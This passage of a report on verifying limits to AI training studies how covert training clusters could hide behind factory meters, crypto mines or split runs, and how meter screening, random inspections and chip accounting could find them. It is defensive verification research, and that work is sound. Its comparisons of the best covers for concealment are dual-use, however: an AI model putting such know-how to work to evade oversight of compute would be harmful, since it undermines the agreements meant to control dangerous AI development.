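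The one-fifth rule is an assumption, so the next table estimates how many hosts there would be if a cluster could take a smaller or larger share of a site's load. Parshall's inspection figures imply that about 21,000 American sites average more than 1 MW, about 690 more than 16 MW and about fifty more than 150 MW. Across that range, the number of sites above a given load falls by a factor of about 2.3 each time the load doubles, and the table's estimates use this pattern.

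| Largest share that goes unnoticed | Hosts for 1 MW | Hosts for 10 MW | Hosts for 30 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1,300 | 80 | 20 |
| One-fifth (Parshall) | 3,000 | 180 | 50 |
| One-third | 5,600 | 340 | 90 |
| One-half | 9,300 | 550 | 150 |

*US sites, excluding mines and data centers. Most figures are interpolated; the 20 hosts in the one-tenth row are extrapolated.*

Raising the fraction from one-tenth to one-half multiplies the number of hosts by about seven. For a 30 MW cluster, the highest count is only 150 hosts, about the number of known mines, so the choice of rule hardly affects whether a verifier could visit them all. For a 1 MW cluster, the choice matters a lot because it can raise the number of visits from 1,300, a modest program, to 9,300, a large one.

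The right share surely varies by industry. A small change would be visible at a smelter that runs at constant power for months, but a large one might not be at a steel mill that starts and stops its furnaces. Parshall tested a simple screen that flags a meter if its monthly energy use rises by at least 20 percent and stays up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 percent of the added clusters that should have triggered it. Those meters were mostly on university and public buildings, and only six buildings in the dataset were industrial, so the one-fifth rule is basically untested for large factories.

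### The three covers compared

The table puts the counts together. Each cell includes all sites at or above the stated size.

| Cluster | US crypto mines (2024) | Data centers worldwide (2023) | Other US sites with at least this load | US hosts under the one-fifth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 137 known; up to about 2,400 more | 2,000–6,000 (interpolated) | 21,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 MW | At least 19; probably most of the 137 | 335–1,325 | 1,300 | 180 |
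| 30 MW | At least 16; probably many more | No count | 340 | 50 |
| 100 MW | At least 2 | No count | 80 | No count; the trend suggests about 12 |

*Mines by maximum draw; data centers by capacity; other sites by average load. "Other US sites" are factories and commercial buildings.*

A 1 MW training cluster would have by far the most sites to hide among if it posed as an ordinary factory or commercial building. EIA's list hardly covers crypto mines of this size. A verifier would need to screen electricity records before sending inspectors to any site.

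At 10 MW, data centers may be the largest group, but inspectors would look for AI chips there first, so a real factory is probably better cover. The United States has about 180 factories that could host a cluster, so inspectors could visit them all, starting with those whose power use had risen without a matching rise in output. A standalone building that merely claims to be a factory could blend in with 1,300 real ones, but it would have to explain its lack of deliveries.

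A 30 MW AI cluster in the United States could most easily pass as a crypto mine, as long as mines don't have to be declared. This cover needs no help from an industrial company, and 30 MW is a normal load for a mine. The obvious checks are whether the site receives payouts from a mining pool, how it responds to high power prices and, if doubt remains, a visit. If an agreement required mines to be declared, the best remaining cover would be one of about fifty large industrial sites, but someone would have to explain the plant's energy balance to an inspector.

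At 100 MW, mines and factories are few enough to check one by one, and a declared AI campus has the most room to hide a cluster. The New Carlisle campus could fit ten clusters of this size. A verifier worried about training runs this large would probably learn more from meters inside the known campuses than from another search for unknown buildings.

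## Grid records and inspection models: finding runs split across small sites

The counts so far assume that one site does all the training. Simulations that Robi Rahman published in May 2026 indicate that a developer could divide a run among many sites, each below the registration limit of 16 H100e, though it would lose more efficiency as it added sites. The verifier would then have no large building to look for, but finding any one site could expose the whole run. Parshall asks whether electricity records and random inspections could find one in time.

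### Small sites with their own meter

Parshall thinks a cluster of 16 H100s is very unlikely to be in a private house, because the 26 kW load would stand out on a home meter and cooling it would probably take a second air conditioner running all year. Excluding homes leaves about 20 million commercial meters and 1 million industrial ones in the United States.

Average load alone narrows the search only moderately. Parshall estimates from a government survey that 943,000 (±39,000) of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings, or 16 percent, draw more than 25 kW on average.

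Load factor narrows the search much further, because few businesses use as much power at night as in the day. Of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, about 7,100 would look like a training site on both tests. Inspectors could visit them all within a year, since the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections annually.

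The national estimate is based on only six buildings, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 2,600 to 15,500. The sample is also mostly university and public buildings, so it may include too few cold stores and other businesses that run all night. A computer model of the national building stock has almost no buildings with such steady loads, but Parshall found that the model makes demand more uneven than it really is. Even 15,500 buildings would be manageable.

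Escaping the test is also expensive. A cluster that ran only half the day would do half the computation, so the developer would need twice as many sites to finish on time.

Utilities already hold most of the necessary records. In 2025, 85 percent of commercial meters and 81 percent of industrial meters were smart meters, up from 62 and 58 percent in 2020. These meters usually take readings every 15 minutes or every hour, which is often enough to calculate average load and load factor.

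### Readings from the power lines

A verifier without access to customers' meters could instead check the load on feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to the surrounding streets. The United States has about 200,000 feeders. A typical one carries around 6 MW at its peak, so a 26 kW cluster would account for less than half a percent of the peak load.

Parshall used recordings from the Caltech campus to test whether such a small load would be visible when it switched on. The meters were precise enough, but at a meter carrying about 1 MW, other equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW about once a day. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the line removed much of this background, and the cluster's 26 kW jump was then five to seven times the remaining scatter. However, the largest ordinary jump of the day was still 19 to 24 kW, almost as large as the cluster's.

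This method, called energy balancing, is also better at detecting changes in load than steady loads. A cluster that was already running when monitoring began might show up only when it stopped or restarted.

False alarms are a bigger problem across a whole country. One a day on each feeder would give the verifier about six million a month. Parshall says that feeder data can almost always identify a small site with its own meter, but the tests don't support such a strong claim, because they covered a campus network instead of a utility's feeder with a thousand or more customers. The evidence for checking customers' own meters is much better.

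### Hidden loads that utilities have found

Utilities have years of experience finding hidden loads of about this size, mostly cannabis farms and illegal crypto mines. Parshall collected cases from about ten countries. Parshall says AI wrote the appendix containing most of them, but the Canadian utility's documents support the main figures in the most important case.

In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police records of seized farms that each site drew 20 to 40 kW and that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak. Both figures are rough. The lower end of the load range counts only the lamps, and including ventilation and cooling could raise the load to between 58 and 83 kW per site and reduce the number of sites to between 1,200 and 1,700.

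*Smart Metering program*, a fact sheet from the provincial utility BC Hydro, credits smart meters with reducing electricity theft by more than 80 percent. The utility also compared the power measured at about 9,100 points on its network with the readings of customers' meters downstream, then sent crews to investigate the gaps. But theft had been falling since 2012 and the full comparison began only in 2015, so most of the early improvement must have come from other measures, such as the new meters themselves.

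There may also have been fewer growers to catch. The Tyee (2018) reported that police requests for customers' power bills, usually made to identify cannabis farms, had fallen by 90 percent since 2014. A police spokesperson said there could be many reasons but thought smart meters had made stealing power harder.

An attempt at screening before the smart meters may have backfired. *Letter from Greg Reimer* (Reimer, 2016), an open letter from a BC Hydro executive, says that electricity theft rose sharply after a law let local governments obtain lists of homes with high consumption. The utility's estimate of theft rose from 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 to 850. Some growers had probably begun stealing power to stay off the lists. An opposition politician accused the utility of inflating the theft figures, which Reimer denied. If the figures are right, a verifier would need to look for unbilled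 power as well as unusual bills.

After the program, BC Hydro expected theft to fall to 175 gigawatt-hours a year or less. That average load of up to 20 MW could still power about 770 clusters of 16 H100s. But the utility was trying to stop nearly all theft, while a verifier may need to find only one site. If a run used 131 sites and each independently had a 3 percent chance of being discovered, the verifier would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one.

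Sacramento's utility looked for even smaller loads. According to court filings that Parshall cites, it gave police the addresses of homes using more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kW. A 16-chip cluster uses about seven times as much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented the program's opponents in court, says the utility searched the records of 650,000 customers and sent police more than 33,000 tips. A California judge ended the program because it violated a state law protecting residents' electricity data. Parshall notes that businesses in the United States have weaker protection against such searches than households do, so a screen of commercial meters might be lawful there.

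In Malaysia, officials counted 14,489 premises where miners had stolen power between 2020 and 2025. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports the results of the raids. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) describes four small premises that held 71 machines in total and had operated for about a month. At 3.3 kW per machine, the four premises drew an average of about 59 kW each, roughly twice the load of a 16-chip cluster.

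Russian utilities detect some crypto mines but miss others. An apartment that uses more than 30 to 40 percent of its building's electricity is likely to be inspected. In the Irkutsk region, the local electricity retailer estimated in August 2025 that there were more than 8,000 suspected illegal mining sites and said the real number was significantly higher. In Dagestan, engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning, and the load on the grid fell by 3.2 MW, equivalent to about 900 mining machines. A training run of 10^26 FLOP spread over two years would also draw 3.2 MW.

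China's 2021 crackdown had mixed results too, even though a state-owned grid company helped identify mines. The University of Cambridge estimated that the country's share of Bitcoin mining was almost zero in August of that year and 22 percent in September, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of significant underground mining.

These cases show that utilities can find loads of 20 to 60 kW, but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many sites went undetected. Before British Columbia's utility had smart meters, it recorded 430 to 594 thefts a year, perhaps a tenth of the sites that were stealing power.

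The utilities also had a reason to look, because nearly all the operators were stealing electricity or running a business on a household tariff. Parshall points out that an operator who paid the bill on a commercial meter would be found only if a regulator asked for the search.

The cases are therefore reasonable evidence about a private developer in a country whose government enforces the agreement, but they provide very little evidence about a government hiding its own project. In almost every case, the police and the utility were on the searcher's side. A government could tell both to leave a site alone, and it could alter the records before a foreign verifier saw them.

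### Small sites behind a larger customer's meter

Neither method works well if the cluster draws its power behind a larger host site's meter. The host's daily cycle hides the cluster's steady load. Energy balancing shows no missing power, because the host's meter records the cluster's use and the host pays for it.

Under Parshall's one-fifth rule, a 16-chip cluster would need a host site that draws about 128 kW on average, and roughly 235,000 American sites are large enough. The number falls to about 21,000 for 128 chips and about 690 for 2,048 chips. About fifty large industrial sites could hide a 30 MW cluster.

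An agency the size of OSHA could not visit even 235,000 sites within two years. But the verifier doesn't have to visit them all, because splitting a run across many sites gives random inspections many chances to find part of it.

### How many random inspections are enough

Suppose that n of N possible hosts each contain a hidden cluster, and that inspectors visit k hosts chosen at random, never the same one twice. Any particular hidden site escapes inspection with probability 1 − k/N. When n is much smaller than N, all of them escape with probability of about

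(1 − k/N)^n.

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, this must equal 0.05. Solving for k gives

k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)).

Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP over two years needs 131 clusters of 16 chips, about 6 percent more than if splitting caused no loss. With 235,000 possible hosts, the formula gives about 5,300 inspections, or 2,650 a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 clusters, so the number of inspections rises to about 24,000 a year.

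When there are many hidden sites, the formula is close to k = 3N/n. In the larger example, one host in 1,800 contains a cluster, so inspectors have to visit about 3 × 1,800 = 5,400 hosts.

| Training total (FLOP) | Chips per site | Hidden sites | Possible hosts | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 16 | 13 | 235,000 | 24,112 |
| 10^25 | 128 | 2 | 21,000 | 8,239 |
| 10^25 | 2,048 | 1 | 690 | 329 |
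| 10^26 | 16 | 131 | 235,000 | 2,649 |
| 10^26 | 128 | 18 | 21,000 | 1,627 |
| 10^26 | 2,048 | 1 | 690 | 329 |
| 10^27 | 16 | 1,313 | 235,000 | 267 |
| 10^27 | 128 | 174 | 21,000 | 181 |
| 10^27 | 2,048 | 12 | 690 | 77 |

*Inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years, if every visit to a hidden site succeeds.*

All nine figures assume that inspectors know the size of the clusters and therefore which hosts to consider. In practice they wouldn't know, and a small cluster could be inside a very large host. Parshall's harsher estimate, which covers every size at once, is about 40,000 inspections a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP, 6,700 for 10^26 and 800 for 10^27.

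OSHA's 30,000 annual inspections would be enough for the two larger runs but not for the smallest. A willing country may be able to carry out more. The Spanish utility Endesa made about 428,000 inspections for electricity fraud in 2024 and found some 71,000 cases. Searching a factory for a cluster takes longer than examining a meter, but there is precedent for making 40,000 visits a year.

The figures also depend on the number of hosts in a country. Parshall counted them only for the United States, and a country with three times as many would need three times as many inspections. Better chips increase the number of hosts. If each reduction in load keeps adding hosts at about the same rate, 50% more of them could hide an 18 kW B200 server, and inspections would rise by 50% too.

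The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would help inspectors by limiting the memory of an unregistered cluster as well as its speed. If covert sites stayed within the memory limit, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 298 sites instead of 131, and 1,172 inspections a year would be enough. The limit doesn't help against a developer who finds a way around it.

Inspectors who have a 95 percent chance of finding a hidden site within two years can still find it only near the end of that period. Their chance of finding one in the first year is 78 percent if there are 131 hidden sites, but only 48 percent if there is a single site. One cluster of 2,048 H100s could complete 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it before the run ended, inspectors would have to make visits at a rate of about 3,400 a year, ten times the rate in the table.

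### Why splitting helps small runs most

Splitting a training run across smaller clusters has two opposite effects on a verifier's search. More metered sites can power a smaller cluster, so the verifier has more places to search. But the run also needs more clusters, so each visit is more likely to find one.

Moving a 10^27 FLOP training run from clusters of 2,048 chips to clusters of 16 increases the number of possible hosts about 340-fold, but it also increases the number of hidden sites from 12 to 1,313. These effects nearly cancel, so the inspections needed rise only from 77 to 267 a year.

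At 10^25 FLOP, the same move increases the number of hidden sites only from 1 to 13, because the run needs 200 chips and would use a small part of the larger cluster's capacity over two years. The number of hosts still rises 340-fold, so the inspections needed rise from 329 to more than 24,000 a year.

Random inspection on its own is close to useless at 10^24 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would begin their ban. A two-year run of that size needs about 20 H100s, which fit in two small clusters. By the same formula, inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year. A verifier would have to rely on other evidence, such as chip records or whistleblowers.

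Large divided runs are also more exposed to whistleblowers, since each host adds people who might notice or talk. Parshall estimates that 131 sites would keep at least one or two technicians busy full-time with repairs, not counting electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff. If two people at each host knew about the project and each had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report over two years would be over 99 percent with 131 hosts, but only 41 percent with 13. The 1 percent is invented, and the real figure would probably be lower in a government project with carefully chosen staff, but large runs would still be more likely to be reported than small ones.

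Better training methods gradually weaken this protection. At the treaty rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP could match today's 10^26 after 5.7 years. To keep preventing runs with that capability, a verifier would then need about 24,000 inspections a year instead of 2,650.

### What chance of discovery would deter a covert run

The goal of 95 percent is a political choice. Parshall suggests basing it on how the other party weighs the risks, using a condition from the theory of inspection games. A rational party stays within the agreement if its expected loss from cheating exceeds its expected gain:

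P(caught) × penalty > (1 − P(caught)) × gain

Rearranging this gives

P(caught) > gain/(gain + penalty).

If the gain and the penalty are equally large, a chance of discovery just above 50 percent is enough to deter a violation. A 95 percent chance deters any party that values success at less than 19 times the penalty, and a 99 percent chance raises that limit to 99 times.

For the run with 131 hidden sites, these three goals take about 620, 2,650 and 4,100 inspections a year. Moving from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 55 percent more inspections but would deter a party with five times as much to gain. Even 99 percent might be too low to deter a government that expected a frontier model to give it a decisive military advantage.

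The condition assumes that a party gains nothing if it is caught. That is reasonable if discovery stops the run, but not if it comes after training has finished and the party keeps the model. Then the party has the gain either way, and the threat works only if

P(caught) × penalty > gain.

If the gain is larger than the penalty, no chance of discovery is high enough to deter the party. Inspectors therefore need to find the run early, or the agreement needs a way to make the party give up the finished model. Deterrence also depends on the chance of discovery the party believes it faces, which may be lower than the one the verifier calculated.

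### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The next table changes the assumptions behind the estimate for 16-chip clusters.

| Assumption changed | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 | 2,650 | 270 |
| Inspectors don't know the cluster size | 40,000 | 6,700 | 800 |
| The meter screen misses some clusters | 46,000 | 5,000 | 510 |
| Half of visits to hidden sites fail | 48,000 | 5,300 | 530 |
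| Screen misses and failed visits together | 92,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| No meter screen at all | 126,000 | 13,800 | 1,400 |

*Inspections a year for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years. The last row applies the sampling formula to the 1.22 million accounts that Parshall estimates average at least as much as a 16-chip cluster.*

The third row allows for the 17 to 26 percent of clusters that Parshall's monthly energy screen missed at smaller hosts, those with less than five times the cluster's load. The basic counts leave out these misses. Including them nearly doubles the number of inspections, because there are several times as many smaller hosts as large ones.

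The table leaves out the time spent on false alarms. With no cluster added, the screen flagged 17 of 804 meters. At the same rate, it would flag about 26,000 of the 1.22 million accounts. A new production line or a longer working day would explain many of these flags, and the verifier could check some explanations without a visit. Even so, checking the false alarms could take more work than the random inspections for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

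An inspector might also visit the right host and miss the run. No data exist on how often this would happen, so the 50 percent in the table is illustrative. At that rate, if failures are independent, the number of inspections needed doubles for a run split across many sites. For a run at a single site, it rises more than fourfold, because inspectors must return to hosts they have already visited.

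The doubtful assumption is that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the cluster. Parshall warns that a cluster hidden well enough to pass one inspection would probably pass the next. The same could be true across sites. If one developer prepared all 131 hosts in the same way and inspectors failed to recognize the cluster at the first, they might well fail at the others, and the large number of sites would no longer improve their chance of detecting it. How well inspectors are trained could matter more than how many visits they make.

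Parshall limits the conclusions to the domestic case, in which the verifier can trust measurements from the grid and from customers' meters. If the verifier knew only which accounts were large enough to supply a cluster, it would need about five times as many inspections, as the last row shows. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would still be less than half the number of inspections OSHA does in a year.

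A false list of hosts would do more damage than false meter readings. The formula gives every hidden site the same chance of selection, but inspectors would never select a site missing from the list, however many inspections they made. A foreign verifier would need its own list of buildings, perhaps based on satellite images, and the right to enter any of them at short notice. If an agreement exempted military bases or other state facilities, the calculation wouldn't apply to them.

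Off-grid sites pose a similar problem because they generate all their own electricity and don't appear in a utility's records. Parshall leaves them for future work. Fuel deliveries or emissions might reveal them, but there seems to be no estimate of how many places a verifier would have to check.

The last assumption is that owners must declare crypto mines and data centers. Without that rule, a covert developer would have little reason to divide a run, because the 131 small clusters together draw about 3.4 MW and could all fit in one uninspected medium-sized data center.

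## Chip counts and expert estimates: how large a hidden project could be

Inspectors who search for buildings can't tell how many clusters they have missed, so counting chips provides a useful separate check. If a verifier knows how many AI chips the factories have made and who owns most of them, the number unaccounted for gives a rough idea of how large a covert project could be. The danger from those chips depends on whether a state could hide them, at one large site or many small ones, and on what it could build with them.

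### Counting chips by owner

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it places 1.12 million in China and assigns 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

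The limit is very approximate because Epoch AI does not follow individual chips but estimates the large cloud companies' shares from analysts' figures and capital spending. An error of 6 or 7 percent in the 15.7 million would be as large as the unexplained million. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake of about that size. It had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly from the "other" category, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e, or 5 percent. If Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures before the correction, their 3.36 million should be about 2.4 million. Because 1 million H100e is about 5 percent of 20.2 million, the 20.2 million "chips" also appear to be H100e.

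A known owner could also hide chips. The count shows which company bought them but not which building they are in, and a government could divert chips from a company whose purchases are fully documented. The number of hidden chips could therefore exceed the unexplained million, so that figure is more useful as a guide to where a verifier should ask questions first than as an upper limit.

The world total has also grown. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the 20.2 million figure is for the end of 2025 and the total grows at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's catalog of large sites implies a lower total. At the average efficiency of the four giant sites in the earlier table, the catalog's 15.1 gigawatts would power about 16 million H100e. If that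 is 46 percent of the world's AI compute, the total is about 35 million. If 5 percent is still untraced, that would now be around 2 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. At the end of 2025, a million hidden H100e would have been about half of China's stock but only 7 percent of America's. A Chinese verifier would therefore have at least as much reason to worry about gaps in the records as an American one. American analysts, meanwhile, don't know China's total very well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the estimates vary enough to justify new monitoring of cloud providers, and expresses hope that the US government has a better secret figure. If the total is that uncertain, analysts would find it hard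 to notice that a tenth of it was missing.

### How smuggled chips come to light

Smuggling provides the best evidence about chips missing from official records. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China.

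Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100e. Investigators have therefore found traces of a little less than half of the smuggled compute if the median estimate is right, and less than a fifth if the highest is right.

According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, and several resellers and start-ups in China told reporters that the chips were easy to get. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. In Singapore, the authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, which would hold about 7,800 H100s at the same price.

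Buyers' paperwork can also reveal a large site. Bloomberg reporters found plans for 39 Chinese data centers with about 115,000 restricted chips by reading investment documents, tenders and company filings, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. One state-owned site in Xinjiang accounted for about 80,500 of the chips, which would draw roughly 130 MW. The plans don't prove that the chips arrived, but the reporters learned the site's size and location from them without having to recognize it in a satellite image.

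A covert government project would probably leave less paperwork than smugglers or private developers do. Smugglers have to find customers, and developers who need investors or local permits have to describe their plans. A government that takes chips from a company it controls doesn't have to do either. Any evidence that leaks may come too late, because an indictment usually describes chips that left long ago and may not establish where they are now. But investigators found 300,000 H100e even without the inspection rights and complete sales records that an agreement could provide.

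### One large site

Koopmanschap and Barten believe that a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they can't fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Sites in that range would need 16 to 160 MW if they used H100s. The smallest could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five months, and the largest in two weeks.

They reason mostly about how each detection method fails. They judge that satellites, aircraft and power records are each only partly effective against a deliberately hidden site of 100,000 H100e, and ineffective against one of 10,000. A government hiding its own project could also refuse access to its airspace and power records, leaving a foreign verifier with only satellites and intelligence work.

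These are judgments, and Koopmanschap and Barten call the range of what concealment could achieve very uncertain, which is reflected in its width. A 16 MW site would have many innocent sites around it that draw as much power, while a 160 MW site would be among the largest electricity users in most countries and would involve far more people in its construction. It would therefore make sense to be much more confident of finding the larger site, though a hidden site of either size can't be ruled out.

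Using several detection methods helps. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals lists five methods each for Baker and colleagues and for *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025). Both include satellites, aircraft, whistleblower protections, and human intelligence, which covers informants and interviews. Harack and colleagues add power records, and Baker and colleagues add cyber and signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications.

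Suppose satellites, power records and human sources each have a 40 percent chance of revealing a particular site. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one will reveal it is 78 percent, or 64 percent without the power records. Adding aircraft would help less than this calculation implies, because aircraft and satellites both observe the outside of the building, while someone who has worked inside is a more independent source.

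### Many smaller sites

Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about smaller sites in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, the same as 5,500 American homes use, and consider that too little to be a useful sign of a secret data center. Parshall's allowance for cooling would raise the figure to 8 MW, still below the 10 MW at which satellite images become reliable.

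In 2024, Scher and Thiergart worried mainly that a state might connect many such clusters. A run that needed 100,000 H100s could use twenty data centers with 5,000 each, and they thought a government would accept a 30 percent higher cost to split it this way. Since then, single clusters have become more of a concern. A cluster of 5,000 H100s can complete 10^26 FLOP in about ten months, while one with 5,000 newer GB200 chips needs little more than four months and still draws slightly less than 10 MW. If most frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic says of its own, one such cluster would be enough for the final training run.

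Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should mainly track chips rather than look for data centers. Most data centers contain no AI chips, and some hold classified government systems that no state would willingly open to foreign inspectors. Fewer than twenty factories make the advanced chips, so production is easier to monitor. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none leave. Later, the chips could report their own locations, but only if engineers can stop an owner from extracting the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself.

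Tracking still wouldn't cover chips sold before it starts, but Koopmanschap and Barten observe that a verifier who controls all new production needs to find hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterward. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data center construction, although they expect the chip records to be more reliable.

The expert estimates apply to each cluster, and a hundred clusters would be harder to hide than one. Even if each had only a 1 percent chance of discovery, independent of the others, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one site would not lead them to all the others, but it would establish that a party had broken the agreement. A state that wanted only enough hardware for one run could stop at one or two clusters, and under the same assumption the chance of finding either would be at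 most about 2 percent.

### How much Plan A expects to stay hidden

The most detailed estimate of a hidden total comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the group's recommended policy, Plan A, succeeds. The United States and China make an agreement in 2029, find nearly all existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Legal AI development then continues slowly, with all research public, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

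*Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates what China could hold back if the United States carries out the plan competently and China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. Commenters on *Plan A*, AI Futures Project's follow-up post about further research, quote its finding that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. The follow-up post warns that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

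The covert project in one branch of the scenario is smaller, with about 500,000 H100e. That is about 0.25 percent of the world's total at the time, which is about 200 million, with about half going to AI research. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives the hidden share as 1.5 percent. That is six times the share in the branch and close to the top of the supplement's range.

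The next table converts the estimates to power, using the earlier figures of 1.6 kW per H100e for H100 servers and 0.85 kW for GB200 servers.

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Basis | Share of world compute | Power on H100s | Power on GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Low end of the range | 0.1% | 320 MW | 170 MW |
| 500,000 | Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 800 MW | 430 MW |
| 1.5 million | Median, before detection | 0.75% | 2,400 MW | 1,300 MW |
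| 2.8 million | High end of the range | 1.4% | 4,500 MW | 2,400 MW |

*Shares of 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.*

Chips will presumably be more efficient by 2028. If computation per watt keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, 2028 chips equivalent to 500,000 H100s would need only about 110 MW. A diverted stock would contain several generations of chips, so its power draw would probably fall between 110 MW and the figure for GB200s.

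That quarter of a percent, 500,000 H100e, is about 220,000 GB200 chips. This equals 40 percent of the 550,000 chips that SpaceXAI had installed at Colossus 2 by September 2026, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. A single site with that much computing power, built with current chips, would be very hard to pass off as ordinary. Divided into clusters of 5,000 GB200 chips, the project would fill about 44 buildings. A state would then have to hide all 44 for a decade or more, which is much harder than hiding one building for one training run.

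Past smuggling suggests that the range may be optimistic. The median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3 percent of the 20.2 million in the world count. Without the 300,000 that investigators have traced, it is still 1.8 percent, a little above the top of Plan A's range. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of that smuggling happened under weak enforcement and many of the chips probably went to ordinary commercial data centers, but it does show that competent enforcement is an important assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten's unexplained million is larger still, at 5 percent, partly because they had only public information, while Plan A's verifiers could use sales records from chip designers and factories.

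The later an agreement begins, the more chips a state could hide. If a state can hide 0.75 percent of the world's chips whenever the agreement begins, it could have hidden about 150,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and could hide 1.5 million in 2029.

### Why a hidden project might progress slowly

The AI Futures Project expects that such a project would exist for years without overtaking legal developers, because AI research depends on computing power and legal developers would have far more. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do most AI research and improve themselves rapidly. The AI Futures Project's best guess in the follow-up post is that this would be six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

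If this rule holds over larger gaps, a project with a fraction 1/r of the compute is slower by a factor of

6^(log₁₀ r).

The scenario's covert project has 500,000 H100e, while legal research has about 100 million, or 200 times as much (r = 200), so the project is about 60 times slower. The rule's confidence interval gives a range of 18 to 120 times slower. With the median of 1.5 million H100e, the project would be about 26 times slower. With 2.8 million, it would need about 16 years to do what unrestricted legal developers could do in one. This is consistent with Alexander's summary that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

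The rule is the AI Futures Project's guess for a tenfold difference, and applying it to a 200-fold difference extrapolates far beyond that. The team says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The calculation also covers a whole intelligence explosion, so a hidden project that was already close to a dangerous capability when the agreement began would need to make less progress.

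How much a hidden project matters also depends on what AI development everyone else is allowed to do. According to one reply in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, because legal AI keeps advancing, but might bring a large one under a complete halt. By 2040, a covert project under a halt might have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while negotiators were still arguing about how to restart legal development. According to the same reply, it isn't obvious how such a case would turn out.

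The commenter who prompted this reply was less worried, and put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent in a world serious enough to dismantle its chip factories. The commenter also thought that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a project without replacements could not run for 16 years, and its slow progress would be a much bigger obstacle. But nobody in the discussion gave data on how long the chips last, and Epoch AI's counts of chips sold don't show this either.

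There was also disagreement about what a covert project could do with a superior AI. Under a halt, the project would have few robots and little other hardware to control, and building more would attract attention. The commenter argued that Plan A is more vulnerable in this respect, because a state could connect its secret AI to the large legal stock of chips and robots on its territory. On this view, having much more legal compute than hidden compute protects the agreement only while the legal compute stays under joint control.

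### Leaked methods and stolen models

Under Plan A, a covert project could copy any published method that works on its hardware, so it wouldn't have to discover everything itself. In *AI 2040*, for example, researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release, which the scenario calls "a huge gift" to any covert projects that exist. Chinese regulators think the method is fine and American regulators are alarmed, but by then everyone has read about it.

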